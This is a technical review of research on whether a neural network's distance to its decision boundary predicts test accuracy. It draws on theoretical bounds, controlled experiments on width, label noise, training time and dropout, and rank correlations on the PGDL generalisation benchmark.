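Sokolić and colleagues give a similar inequality but mistakenly put the $\sqrt 2$ in the numerator. For a network that passes on two coordinates unchanged, $L = 1$. At $(1, 0)$, the output margin is 1 and the distance to the decision boundary $x_1 = x_2$ is 0.71, but their formula would give a lower bound of 1.41 on that distance.

The lower bound is often far below the true distance. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of the spectral norms is $2 \times 2 = 4$, so the bound is four times too small. If ten layers each added a factor of 2 in this way, the bound would be 1,024 times too small. Sokolić and colleagues therefore also give a tighter version that uses only the steepest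 slope between the sample and its closest boundary point, but nobody can compute that slope exactly for a large network either.

Bartlett and colleagues' theorem guarantees a low test error when the output margin is large relative to $R$. A large output margin relative to $L$ guarantees a large boundary distance. However, a network with large distances may still have small output margins relative to $R$, in which case the theorem gives no useful limit on its error. The two guarantees therefore don't prove that a large distance leads to low test error, or that low test error implies a large distance.

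Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and again with random labels, for which no network can do better than chance on new images. The raw output margins looked similar in both cases, but the margins under random labels were clearly smaller once divided by the spectral complexity and the size of the data. The divided margins also stabilized during training while the weights kept growing, and they were larger for the easy digits of MNIST than for CIFAR-10.

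However, this test is very coarse. CIFAR-100, which sorts the same kind of photographs into 100 classes, came out as difficult as CIFAR-10 with random labels, even though a network can learn something from CIFAR-100's real labels. A measure that separates learnable labels from random ones may still fail to separate two networks with test accuracies of 90% and 92%.

### From errors in noise to distances

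The opposite argument starts with errors and derives a distance. Add Gaussian noise of size $s$ to an image, so that each pixel value changes by an independent random amount with standard deviation $s$, and suppose that the network mislabels a share $m$ of the noisy copies. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at it can cause an error. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation $s$, however many pixels the image has. The distance is therefore exactly

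$$d = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(m),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) give an example with noise of standard deviation $s = 0.1$ and an error rate of $m = 1\%$ in that noise. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$, the distance to the boundary is 0.23. In three dimensions, a typical noise vector has length 0.17, a little less than this distance. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the typical length is 5.5, but the distance is still 0.23. A network can thus label 99% of very noisy images correctly even when the typical noise vector is more than 20 times as long as the distance to the boundary.

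The formula also implies that distance grows slowly as errors become rarer. Reducing $m$ by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the distance, to 0.48.

Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise size at which the network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies, and they searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, a standard attack. Most images fell close to the line predicted for a flat boundary. The largest deviations came from an adversarially trained network, whose distances were greater than predicted.

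Single images can depart from it by much more. An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda picture as a miniature poodle, which predicts a distance of about 0.25. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.19, but an attack that allowed any wrong class found one at 0.024. The rate of one kind of error in noise indicates the distance to that part of the boundary, but another part may be much closer.

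Without the assumption that the boundary is flat, the equation becomes an inequality. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, for any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$ of an error when $m$ is below one half. This bound applies to distances from the noisy copies, not to the distance from the clean image.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove that when a sample lies near a locally flat boundary, the chance that a random perturbation crosses it shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The median test accuracy was 95.8%, yet an attack could change the label of about 90% of test images. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. At least one perturbation changed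 the label for only 0.17% of the images when the perturbations were up to twice as long as the smallest successful attack, for 2.6% at up to five times the length, and for 41% at up to ten times.

The last figure is far too high for a flat boundary. If the attacks had found the closest points on flat boundaries, random perturbations up to ten times as long should have succeeded on fewer than one image in 30,000. Either the attacks missed much closer points or the boundaries bend towards the images. The flat model explains why random noise is much less effective than an attack, but it is not a reliable way to estimate boundary distances from one network's errors in noise.

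More importantly for predicting test accuracy, $m$ is the error rate on noisy copies of one image, and new photographs are not noisy copies of old ones. Ford and colleagues say that their results do not contradict reports that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images while increasing the distances. Linking distance to test error would require a further theorem that connects errors in noise to errors on clean new images, and none of this work provides one.

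### A dataset where test error limits the distance

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues prove a link between distance to the decision boundary and test error for an artificial dataset. Its two classes are random points on two concentric spheres, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Most of their experiments use 500 dimensions.

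Their theorem concerns the average distance $D$ from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest point on that sphere that the model mislabels. If the model mislabels a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, then in $n$ dimensions, up to a constant factor,

$$D \le \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof uses the fact that errors are farthest from the rest of the sphere when they form a cap around one pole. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap covering 1% of the surface extends nearly to the equator and is close to most points. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% means that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

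The theorem assumes this data distribution but nothing about the model. A straight path from a correctly classified point to a misclassified one must cross the decision boundary, so the limit also applies to the average boundary distance. It follows that if the average distance is $D$, the error rate is at most about $\Phi(-D\sqrt n)$, so a large enough distance guarantees a low test error for this distribution.

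That is still only a bound, but the trained networks came close to it. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures and five training-set sizes, and measured their test error and average distance at several points during training. A network with 29 million weights and one with a single hidden layer followed nearly the same curve of error against distance. On this dataset, then, the average distance could give a rough estimate of the test error.

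The estimate would be very sensitive to errors in the distance. Suppose the true average distance is 0.104, which corresponds to a 1% error rate. If a search overestimated that distance by 20%, the estimated error rate would be 0.26%. DeepFool overestimated distances by roughly that much on CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Brau and colleagues.

Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether the limit matters for real images. For MNIST, they constructed a set of errors that contains 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. Any limit that applies to all models must therefore be at least 6.59 at a 1% error rate. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had an average distance of only 1.3, so its distances could grow about fivefold before such a limit forced its test error to fall. On MNIST, the theorem's mechanism does not prevent two networks with the same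 accuracy from having very different distances.

One of the spheres experiments trained a simple network with squared activations, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. The network classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of them were outside this range. The estimated error rate was still only about $10^{-20}$, because the errors in the coefficients almost always cancel out for a random point. An attacker can move the point along the badly fitted axes, where the errors add up.

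### Accurate networks with small distances

The next results concern networks that training itself produces. They start from a known property of gradient descent with very small steps and the usual classification losses. Once a two-layer ReLU network fits its training data, further training turns its weights towards a solution of a particular problem: find the smallest weights that give every training sample a score of at least 1 in favour of its own class. (Strictly, training reaches a stationary point of this problem, which need not be the best solution.)

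For a linear classifier, the support vector machine rule makes the smallest boundary distance as large as possible. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that gradient methods can fail to do this for a network with one hidden layer. They assume two classes and training points of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, nearly at right angles to one another and generally fewer than $d$ in number. If there are about $d$ such points and each class has a substantial share of them, a single perturbation, added for one class and subtracted for the other, changes the trained network's label for every training point. The length of this perturbation does not grow with $d$. Another two-layer network fits the same points, but changing its labels takes perturbations of length proportional to $\sqrt d$.

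This theorem covers only training points, so the trained network might also be inaccurate on new data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) covers test points too. Its data come from $k$ clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are again nearly at right angles, and the training set must contain slightly more than $k$ samples, enough to include every cluster. With high probability, every network that training can converge to has a test error close to zero, yet a perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes its prediction on almost every test point. An equally accurate network exists with boundary distances proportional to $\sqrt d$.

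An example with 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions shows where the factor of $\sqrt k$ comes from. The cluster centres have length 100 and are exactly at right angles to each other, so any two are 141 apart.

One classifier's weights are the sum of all the cluster centres, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other, divided by 10,000. At each centre its score has the correct sign and size 1, and the weights have length 0.1, so the boundary distance is $1/0.1 = 10$. The other classifier has one ReLU unit per cluster, which is active only near that cluster. At each centre its score is 2 and the slope is 0.04, so the boundary distance is $2/0.04 = 50$.

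Both classifiers label every centre correctly. The first responds to 100 directions everywhere, so a perturbation that moves a little against each of them has a large combined effect. The second responds to only one direction near each centre. Frei and colleagues prove that trained networks behave like the first classifier in this respect, however many hidden units they have. Training does not find the solution with large distances to the decision boundary.

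These theorems show that a network can be accurate without large boundary distances, but they do not refute the ranking claim for networks that people train in practice. In the setting of Frei and colleagues, every fully trained network has nearly zero test error and small distances, so there are no differences in accuracy for the distance to predict. They built the large-distance network in the proof by hand. The setting is narrow, with two layers, two classes, infinitely small steps and tidy clusters. "Small" is relative to $\sqrt d$, so the theorem matters only when there are many clusters.

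Later work has begun to relax or vary these conditions. *Feature Averaging* (2024) analyses how gradient descent proceeds in two-layer networks on similar data, whereas the earlier proofs described only its end point. In *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) study linear networks with any number of layers on a constructed set of $2^d$ points. The network labels every point correctly, and the two classes are at least a constant times $\sqrt d$ apart, but a perturbation of constant length can change the label it gives to any point. The network relies on one combination of the inputs, so an attacker has to change only that combination. In nine of the ten networks they trained with $d = 12$, the size of this effect was close to the predicted value. The tenth had not learned the direction that the prediction assumes.

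### Adding errors and distances together

Some recent theory studies error under attack, which combines accuracy and distance in one number, so a result about that number need not link the two. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the first bound of its type for deep networks on the robust generalisation gap, the difference between test and training loss when an attacker may perturb every sample by up to $\varepsilon$ in length. The bound assumes fully connected layers with limited weights.

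Loss under attack is never lower than ordinary loss, so their result also bounds the ordinary test loss. However, the bound is tighter with $\varepsilon$ set to zero, because the training loss under attack is at least as high as the ordinary training loss and the complexity term grows with $\varepsilon$. Large boundary distances keep the training loss under attack low, but they don't make the bound tighter than the one at $\varepsilon = 0$, which ignores those distances.

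Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, separate the two components explicitly. For two classes, they define three quantities:

- The ordinary excess risk, $E_0$, is the classifier's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier.
- The boundary susceptibility, $B_r$, is the probability that a perturbation of length at most $r$ can change a new sample's label. In other words, it is the share of new samples with a boundary distance of at most $r$.
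- The adversarial excess risk, $E_r$, is the error rate under such perturbations, minus the *ordinary* error rate of the best possible classifier.

Their theorem holds for every classifier and every distribution of data:

$$\tfrac12\,(E_0 + B_r) \;\le\; E_r \;\le\; E_0 + B_r.$$

An exact version replaces $B_r$ with the share of samples that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within $r$ of the boundary. Suppose a perfect classifier is possible, and a network mislabels 10% of new samples. Suppose also that 30% of all samples lie within $r$ of its boundary, made up of 25% that the network labels correctly and 5% that it mislabels. An attacker can add errors on the 25%, so the adversarial excess risk is $10 + 25 = 35\%$, which is between the theorem's limits of 20% and 40%.

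The split is useful, but neither term can be calculated from the other, so knowing how many samples are near the boundary is not enough to determine the network's error rate. A total of 35% could come from an ordinary error of 5% with 30% of samples correct but close to the boundary, or from an ordinary error of 30% with 5% correct but close.

Zhang and colleagues also find that the two terms depend on different features of the problem. They assume that the probability of each class varies smoothly with the input, more smoothly in some directions than in others. The best achievable ordinary error depends on an average of the smoothness over all directions. The error that perturbations unavoidably add depends on the least smooth direction and remains even with unlimited data. If the class probabilities vary more smoothly in the other directions, a classifier can learn them from fewer samples,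 but the added error stays of the same order.

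## Does the distance track accuracy when only one factor changes?

No theorem establishes how boundary distance relates to accuracy on real photographs, so researchers have to measure both. The simplest experiments change only one factor in a network or its training.

### Width

In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) trained networks of 11 sizes on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, with three random starts per size. The MNIST networks had a single hidden layer of between 100 and 10,000 units. The CIFAR-10 networks had four convolutional layers, with 10 channels in the first layer of the narrowest network and 64 in the first layer of the widest. All sizes trained for the same number of epochs (passes through the training data), without early stopping or any other safeguard against overfitting.

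They measured the distance to the decision boundary for 10,000 training images per network, using the constrained optimiser that Mouton later compared with DeepFool. Each image has nine wrong classes to try, so this took about 8.9 million optimisations per dataset. They left out misclassified images.

Wider networks had larger mean distances and lower test error on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The distances levelled off in the widest MNIST networks but not in the CIFAR-10 ones. Mouton repeated the measurement with the first-order estimate and got nearly the same curves, so the trend does not depend on the search method. This experiment supports the claim that distance tracks accuracy more clearly than any other single-factor experiment.

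### Wrong labels and noise images

The same study trained networks of every size on two damaged versions of each training set. In one version, 20% of the MNIST images or 10% of the CIFAR-10 images had a random wrong label. In the other, the same share of images kept their labels, but random noise with the same average brightness and spread replaced their pixels. The held-out images stayed clean.

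| Damage | Distances of the clean training images | Distances of the damaged images | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | much smaller | smaller still | clearly lower |
| Noise images, MNIST | slightly smaller in narrow networks, unchanged in the widest | smaller than for clean images | about the same |
| Noise images, CIFAR-10 | almost unchanged | about as small as for mislabelled images | somewhat lower |

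Wrong labels therefore lower both distance and accuracy, as the claim predicts. Theunissen and colleagues propose an explanation based on the distance between a training image and the nearest one with a different label. If the network gives both images their assigned labels, the straight line between them must cross the decision boundary, so neither image can be farther from the boundary than from the other image. Suppose two nearly identical handwritten 3s lie 1 apart, and one is relabelled as an 8. Once the network has learned both labels, neither image can be more than 1 from the boundary, and at least one must be within 0.5 of it. The wrong label also reduces the correctly labelled 3's distance to the boundary.

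Researchers measured the distance from each of 10,000 images to the nearest image with a different label, before and after corrupting some of the labels. This distance limits how far an image can be from the decision boundary if the network fits both labels. On MNIST, wrong labels drastically reduced this limit for many images, both clean and mislabelled. Among the 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabelled images with the smallest boundary distances in one of the widest MNIST networks, those closest to the boundary tended to lie close to an image from the other group. Both effects were much weaker on CIFAR-10.

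The explanation is incomplete even on MNIST. Boundary distances were about a tenth of the limit, so the limit rarely stops them from growing. When Mouton fitted a straight line to predict each image's boundary distance from its limit, $R^2$ was only 0.17 on MNIST and 0.11 on CIFAR-10. He concedes that he cannot say exactly how mislabeling reduces the distances.

Noise images do not fit the explanation at all. On MNIST they were at a distance of at least 10 from any image with a different label, so the boundary could have been far from them, but it was still close. Theunissen and colleagues guess, without testing it, that nothing in training pushes the boundary farther from such isolated points once the network has learned their labels.

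The noise images can also make the average distance misleading. Suppose two networks are equally accurate and their clean images lie 2.0 from the boundary, but a fifth of the second network's training images are noise, at a distance of 1.0. The second network's mean distance is $0.8 \times 2.0 + 0.2 \times 1.0 = 1.8$, which wrongly predicts that it is less accurate.

Theunissen and colleagues conclude that average distances are comparable only between networks whose samples contain similar proportions of each kind. Using the same training set for every network helps a lot, but it is not always enough. If one network fails to learn the wrong labels, leaving out misclassified samples removes exactly the images with the smallest distances and raises that network's average. The mean also doesn't represent the typical image well, because most of the distributions had a long tail of large distances.

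### Training time

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) found that distances to the decision boundary shrank during training. The claim suggests that they should grow, since a network usually becomes more accurate as it trains. After every epoch, the researchers ran DeepFool on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images, in both the $\ell_2$ and the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Their main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images.

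Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped during the first epoch, then fell quickly for several epochs and more slowly after that. Test error also fell over much of the same period. Training and test images had about the same average distance throughout. The decline was smaller in a fully connected network on MNIST. Mickisch and colleagues report the same pattern on CIFAR-10 but include no graphs of it.

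The error in DeepFool, which they used to measure distance, varies between networks, so the small decline on MNIST is weak evidence. The larger decline on Fashion-MNIST is harder to dismiss. They describe applying DeepFool to the class probabilities rather than to the scores from which a network computes them. If their software did this, the steps would be too long for confident predictions. In a linear classifier with two classes, for example, the first step would be 1.8 times too long when the winning score leads by 2, and 15 times too long when it leads by 5. Networks usually become more confident as they train, so this error would make the distances appear to grow and cannot explain the decline.

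Mickisch and colleagues considered two explanations for the decline in distance and doubted both. The first was overfitting, which should have raised the test error, but the error was still falling. The second was that the network was too small to combine accuracy with large distances, but the same architecture kept much larger distances under adversarial training. They suggest that training pushes the boundary towards misclassified images, which lie closer to it than the others. Once the boundary passes such an image, the network classifies it correctly, but the image's distance is very small. This does not explain the whole decline, because distances also shrank more generally among correctly classified images.

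Much longer training can reverse the trend. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) attacked test images throughout training with perturbations of a fixed $\ell_\infty$ size. Accuracy under such an attack shows roughly how many correctly classified images lie farther than that size from the decision boundary. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images began to rise after about 10,000 training steps, when accuracy on clean test images had already levelled off. After 200,000 steps, the two were almost equal. Humayun et al. call this late improvement "delayed robustness".

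The two studies cover very different amounts of training. In one MNIST experiment, Humayun and colleagues trained a network on only 1,000 images for 100,000 steps of 200 images each, or 20,000 epochs. The network's resistance to the attacks began to rise after about 2,000 epochs. Mickisch and colleagues say that their results also hold beyond 40 epochs, but they do not report training on this scale.

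A rise in accuracy under attack can also mean that the attack has become worse at finding errors. The attack by Humayun and colleagues follows the gradient of the training loss, and this gradient can vanish once a network is very confident. Burfitt and colleagues found this in networks they had trained for many epochs past the best test loss, where the computer often rounded the gradient to exactly zero.

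In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks whose standard version includes one that needs no gradients, and still found the late rise. It appeared in fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks for images, and in a small language model that predicts the next character of Shakespeare's text. For the language model, they perturbed the lists of numbers that represent the characters. In larger language models from the Pythia family, the rise came earlier in training, which they attribute to the much larger training set.

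Humayun and colleagues trace the late rise to a change in where a network's units switch on or off. Late in training, these places move away from the images and gather near the decision boundary, so the network becomes linear over a wider area around each image. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of the current batch, keeps these places near the training data. When they added it to two CIFAR-10 networks, the late rise either did not happen or came much later.

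When Humayun and colleagues widened a fully connected MNIST network from 20 to 2,000 units, the switching places moved away from the images earlier in training. Theunissen and colleagues trained all widths for the same number of epochs and measured the distances only at the end. Some of the extra distance in their wider networks may therefore come from those networks being further along in the same process.

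Training time provides the strongest evidence against the claim so far. Using mean distance to decide when to stop training the Fashion-MNIST network would have ended training after the first epoch, well before the network reached its best accuracy. Much later in training, distance can grow with almost no change in accuracy. On the artificial spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, however, test error fell steadily as distance grew, so a relationship found on simple data can reverse on real images. Comparing only networks that fit their training data avoids the early phase, but those networks may still differ in how long they trained afterward.

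### Dropout and the amount of boundary

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which often reduces overfitting. Burfitt and colleagues varied this share in the last hidden layer from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks at each setting.

Burfitt and colleagues estimate the boundary's size, which they call its volume, rather than its distance. They do this by measuring the share of random points that fall inside a thin tube around the boundary. For example, if a straight boundary crosses a square with sides of length 1, a tube that extends 0.01 to either side covers 2% of the square, so about 2% of random points fall inside it. If the boundary winds back and forth and is three times as long, about 6% do. A formula Hermann Weyl published in 1939 extends this to curved surfaces in any number of dimensions. As long as the tube is thin, the share of points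 inside it is nearly proportional to the size of the boundary.

To measure the volume near the training data, they drew 100,000 random points from small cubes around the training images and used the fast gradient sign method to check whether each point was inside the tube. They also measured the volume between the classes by taking pairs of training images with different labels, finding a boundary point on the line between each pair, and sampling around those points.

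In convolutional networks, the volume near the training data was usually lowest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best accuracy:

| Convolutional networks | Dropout rate with the least boundary near the training data | Dropout rate with the best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain gradient descent | 0.5, the highest tested | 0.5, the highest tested |
| MNIST, Adam optimiser | 0.3 | about 0.4 |
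| Fashion-MNIST | about 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 to 0.3 | level from 0.3 to 0.5 |

Burfitt and colleagues describe volume as inversely proportional to accuracy, which is too strong. On CIFAR-10, the volume rose again at the higher dropout rates while accuracy stayed level. The volume between the classes generally increased with dropout, even where accuracy was improving, so the result depends on where one measures the volume.

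The results for fully connected networks were less consistent. On MNIST, the volume near the training data was again lowest close to the best dropout rate, about 0.1. On Fashion-MNIST, that volume kept falling as dropout increased, even past the best rate. On CIFAR-10, three small peaks in accuracy coincided with three dips in the volume between the classes, but the measurements were noisy and the match may be chance.

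Burfitt and colleagues also trained most networks for longer at higher dropout rates, so that each could reach its best training accuracy. The CIFAR-10 convolutional networks, for example, trained for 30 epochs without dropout and 80 epochs at a rate of 0.5. Training time itself affects the boundary, so dropout may not account for the whole difference.

A small volume near the training data also doesn't imply a large boundary distance. On MNIST, the random points differed from a training image by up to 0.2 in every pixel value, so they were about 3.2 away from it in the $\ell_2$ norm. Brau and colleagues found an average boundary distance of 1.17 on their MNIST network. Most of the random points were therefore probably much farther from the training image than the closest part of the boundary, which is the only part that boundary distance takes into account.

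### Initialisation

Training starts from random weights, and their typical size can affect which solution the network reaches. In *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021), Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues trained 100 convolutional networks to tell cars from birds, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. All networks had the same architecture and settings except for the standard deviation of the starting weights, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05.

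Banburski and colleagues used output margins, not boundary distances. They divided each network's margins by the product of the sizes of its layers' weights, much as Bartlett and colleagues did. They sorted the results from smallest to largest, plotted them as a curve and measured the area under it. For a fixed number of images, this area amounts to an average of the divided margins.

When the networks were sorted into ten groups of ten, groups with a larger area had a lower average test error. Networks with many images close to their smallest margin had a higher test error. Networks that started from larger weights generally had smaller divided margins and made more errors.

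This broadly agrees with the claim, but dividing by the sizes of the weights gives, at best, a loose lower bound on boundary distance, so the true distances may follow a different pattern. A network that starts with larger weights may also end with larger ones, which would shrink its divided margins whether or not the larger weights were related to its errors. A fairer test would compare networks that start from weights of the same typical size. Averaging over groups of ten also hides how often the measure ranks two individual networks in the wrong order.

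Banburski and colleagues compared two networks that started from different random weights of the same typical size. The networks had test errors of 3.5% and 4.7%, and about 63% of the 200 images with the smallest output margins were the same in both. Chance would give an overlap of about 2%. Whether an image lies near the boundary therefore depends largely on the data, such as whether the other class contains a similar image, but a good deal also depends on the training run.

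The images with small margins also seem to matter most for accuracy. In another experiment, a CIFAR-10 network learned to label all 50,000 training images correctly, then continued training on only the 200 with the smallest output margins. With the best settings, it lost just 0.18 percentage points of test accuracy. A mean over all training images gives those 200 almost no weight.

### Which changes move distance and accuracy together

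Widening a network raises both its mean boundary distance and its accuracy, and wrong labels lower both. Noise images reduce the mean distance on MNIST with little effect on accuracy. During ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST, distance falls while accuracy improves. In very long training without batch normalisation, distance can rise after accuracy has stopped improving. The experiments on dropout and initialisation don't settle the question because neither measured boundary distance itself.

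Boundary distance should therefore look like a good predictor among networks that differ mainly in width, but among networks that differ mainly in training time it could look useless or even rank them in reverse. When many settings vary at once, the result will depend partly on which one affects accuracy most.

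## Can the distance rank networks that differ in many ways?

When someone chooses between trained networks, the candidates usually differ in depth, batch size, dropout and other settings at once. A useful predictor has to rank them anyway, and the PGDL benchmark tests how well a predictor does this. On average, plain boundary distance does only a little better than chance on the benchmark.

### The PGDL benchmark

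Jiang and colleagues asked PGDL contestants to write a program that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number. This number was supposed to be larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap. The final ranking depended only on four tasks that contestants had not seen.

Each task is a set of convolutional networks of one basic design, trained on one image dataset. The VGG-like design stacks fully connected layers on top of blocks of convolutional layers. Network in Network instead averages each final feature over the whole image, which needs far fewer weights than fully connected layers. The fully convolutional design never reduces the image's resolution.

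The organisers varied four to six settings within each task. These include depth, width, dropout rate, batch size (the number of images per training step), learning rate (the size of each weight update) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The SVHN task, which uses photographs of house numbers, has 54 networks, one for every combination of three depths, three dropout rates, three batch sizes and two levels of weight decay.

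All the networks trained to a near-zero loss, so a measure cannot succeed just by detecting which ones fit their training data. Having similar training losses should also help boundary distance, which did worst when networks differed in how far they had trained. Even so, according to Jiang and colleagues, two networks with the same architecture and perfect training accuracy can differ by up to 20 points in test accuracy, depending on the optimiser, learning rate or batch size.

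The organisers ranked contestants by CMI alone, because a plain rank correlation can be high for a measure that only tracks a setting such as depth. They describe CMI as a test of whether a measure is "causally informative", which is too strong, because CMI can only account for settings that the organisers recorded, and in practice for two at a time. A low CMI is therefore more informative than a high one, because it means the measure is nearly useless once two settings are known.

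### The overall result

Mouton computed the first-order estimate for the training images of all 550 networks and ranked the networks in each task by their mean distance.

| Task | Design | Networks | Test accuracy (%) | Kendall's $\tau$ | CMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-like | 96 | 66.8 to 86.3 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| SVHN | Network in Network | 54 | 70.3 to 95.1 | 0.68 | 6.1 |
| CINIC-10, batch normalisation | Fully convolutional | 96 | 53.9 to 67.9 | 0.63 | 15.1 |
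| CINIC-10, no batch normalisation | Fully convolutional | 64 | 25.3 to 66.7 | 0.40 | 10.5 |
| Oxford Flowers | Network in Network | 96 | 58.4 to 73.9 | −0.14 | 0.6 |
| Oxford Pets | Network in Network | 48 | 44.8 to 51.8 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | VGG-like | 64 | 90.4 to 93.6 | −0.12 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | Network in Network | 32 | 84.4 to 93.1 | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| Mean | | | | 0.24 | 4.4 |

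CINIC-10 mixes CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet photographs. "Augmented" means that the networks trained on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images.

A mean correlation of 0.24 means that distance puts about 62% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The last four tasks in the table decided the contest, and on those the mean correlation is only 0.06 and the mean CMI 0.8. Mouton did not tune the measure on the other four, so overfitting cannot explain the difference, and distance works better on SVHN and CINIC-10 than elsewhere.

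The negative values are weak evidence that distance ranks networks in reverse. If the networks in a task were independent, chance would typically produce correlations of about 0.07 in the largest tasks and 0.12 in the smallest. The results for Fashion-MNIST and both CIFAR-10 tasks are hard to distinguish from no relationship. The correlation for Oxford Flowers is about twice as large as chance would typically produce.

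### A high correlation with a low CMI

On SVHN, distance has a correlation of 0.68, which means that it puts 84% of the pairs of networks in the right order. But its CMI is 6.1, when it would be about 37 if distance ordered pairs equally well in every group of networks that CMI compares.

This is probably because distance follows depth and dropout, and little else, on this task. Of the 1,431 possible pairs of SVHN networks, 1,296 differ in depth, dropout or both, so a measure that tracks these two settings will get most pairs right. Distance is of little use for choosing among the six networks that share a given depth and dropout setting and differ only in batch size and weight decay.

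Even 6.1 may overstate how well distance ranks the networks, because CMI ignores direction, so groups in which distance reverses the true order also raise the score. Chance can raise it too, because a group of six networks has only 15 pairs, and random guesses rarely split so few pairs evenly.

A measure can have both a high correlation and a high CMI. On the same networks, the hidden margin at the first layer has a nearly identical correlation, 0.70, and a CMI of 37. Boundary distance itself has a higher CMI but a slightly lower correlation on CINIC-10 with batch normalisation than on SVHN. On CINIC-10 it tracks several settings moderately well, so fixing any two of them removes less of its predictive value.

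### One setting at a time

Mouton used the granulated Kendall coefficient, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting, to find out which settings cause the failures. For depth on SVHN, for example, Mouton computed $\tau$ for three networks with 6, 9 and 12 convolutional layers and the same dropout rate, batch size and weight decay. The coefficient is the average of $\tau$ over all 18 combinations of those other settings.

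On SVHN it is 1.00 for depth, 0.93 for dropout, 0.11 for weight decay and −0.15 for batch size. Distance correctly ordered all 54 pairs that differ only in depth and 52 of the 54 that differ only in dropout. It correctly ordered 15 of 27 pairs for weight decay and 23 of 54 for batch size, about what guessing would achieve.

| Task | Learning rate | Batch size | Weight decay | Dropout | Depth | Width |
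|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | −0.40 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| SVHN | – | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 1.00 | – |
| CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.08 | – | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| CINIC-10, no batch normalisation | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.44 | – | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Oxford Flowers | −0.63 | 0.04 | 0.29 | −0.32 | −0.29 | 0.75 |
| Oxford Pets | – | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0.00 | 0.63 | −0.31 | −0.06 |
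| CIFAR-10, augmented | – | −0.88 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Mean | −0.03 | −0.12 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

A dash means the setting did not vary in that task. Two other settings each varied in only two tasks. The coefficients for the number of fully connected layers were 0.29 on CIFAR-10 and 0.14 on Oxford Pets. The coefficients for whether layers get wider or narrower towards the output were 1.00 and 0.31 on the two CINIC-10 tasks.

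No single hyperparameter explains the failures across tasks. Distance ranks networks that differ in dropout rate almost perfectly on SVHN, but mostly in reverse order on augmented CIFAR-10. When networks differ in learning rate, it ranks them fairly well on CINIC-10 and badly on Oxford Flowers. Batch size looks like the most likely cause, since distance got 15 of 16 pairs wrong on augmented CIFAR-10, but it doesn't explain the failures across tasks either, because its coefficient is positive on both CINIC-10 tasks.

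Mouton concludes that success depends more on the combination of architecture and dataset than on any setting. Neither the architecture nor the dataset determines success on its own. Correlations for the four tasks that use Network in Network range from −0.14 to 0.68. The two CINIC-10 tasks share their images and basic design, but the correlation is 0.63 with batch normalisation and 0.40 without it.

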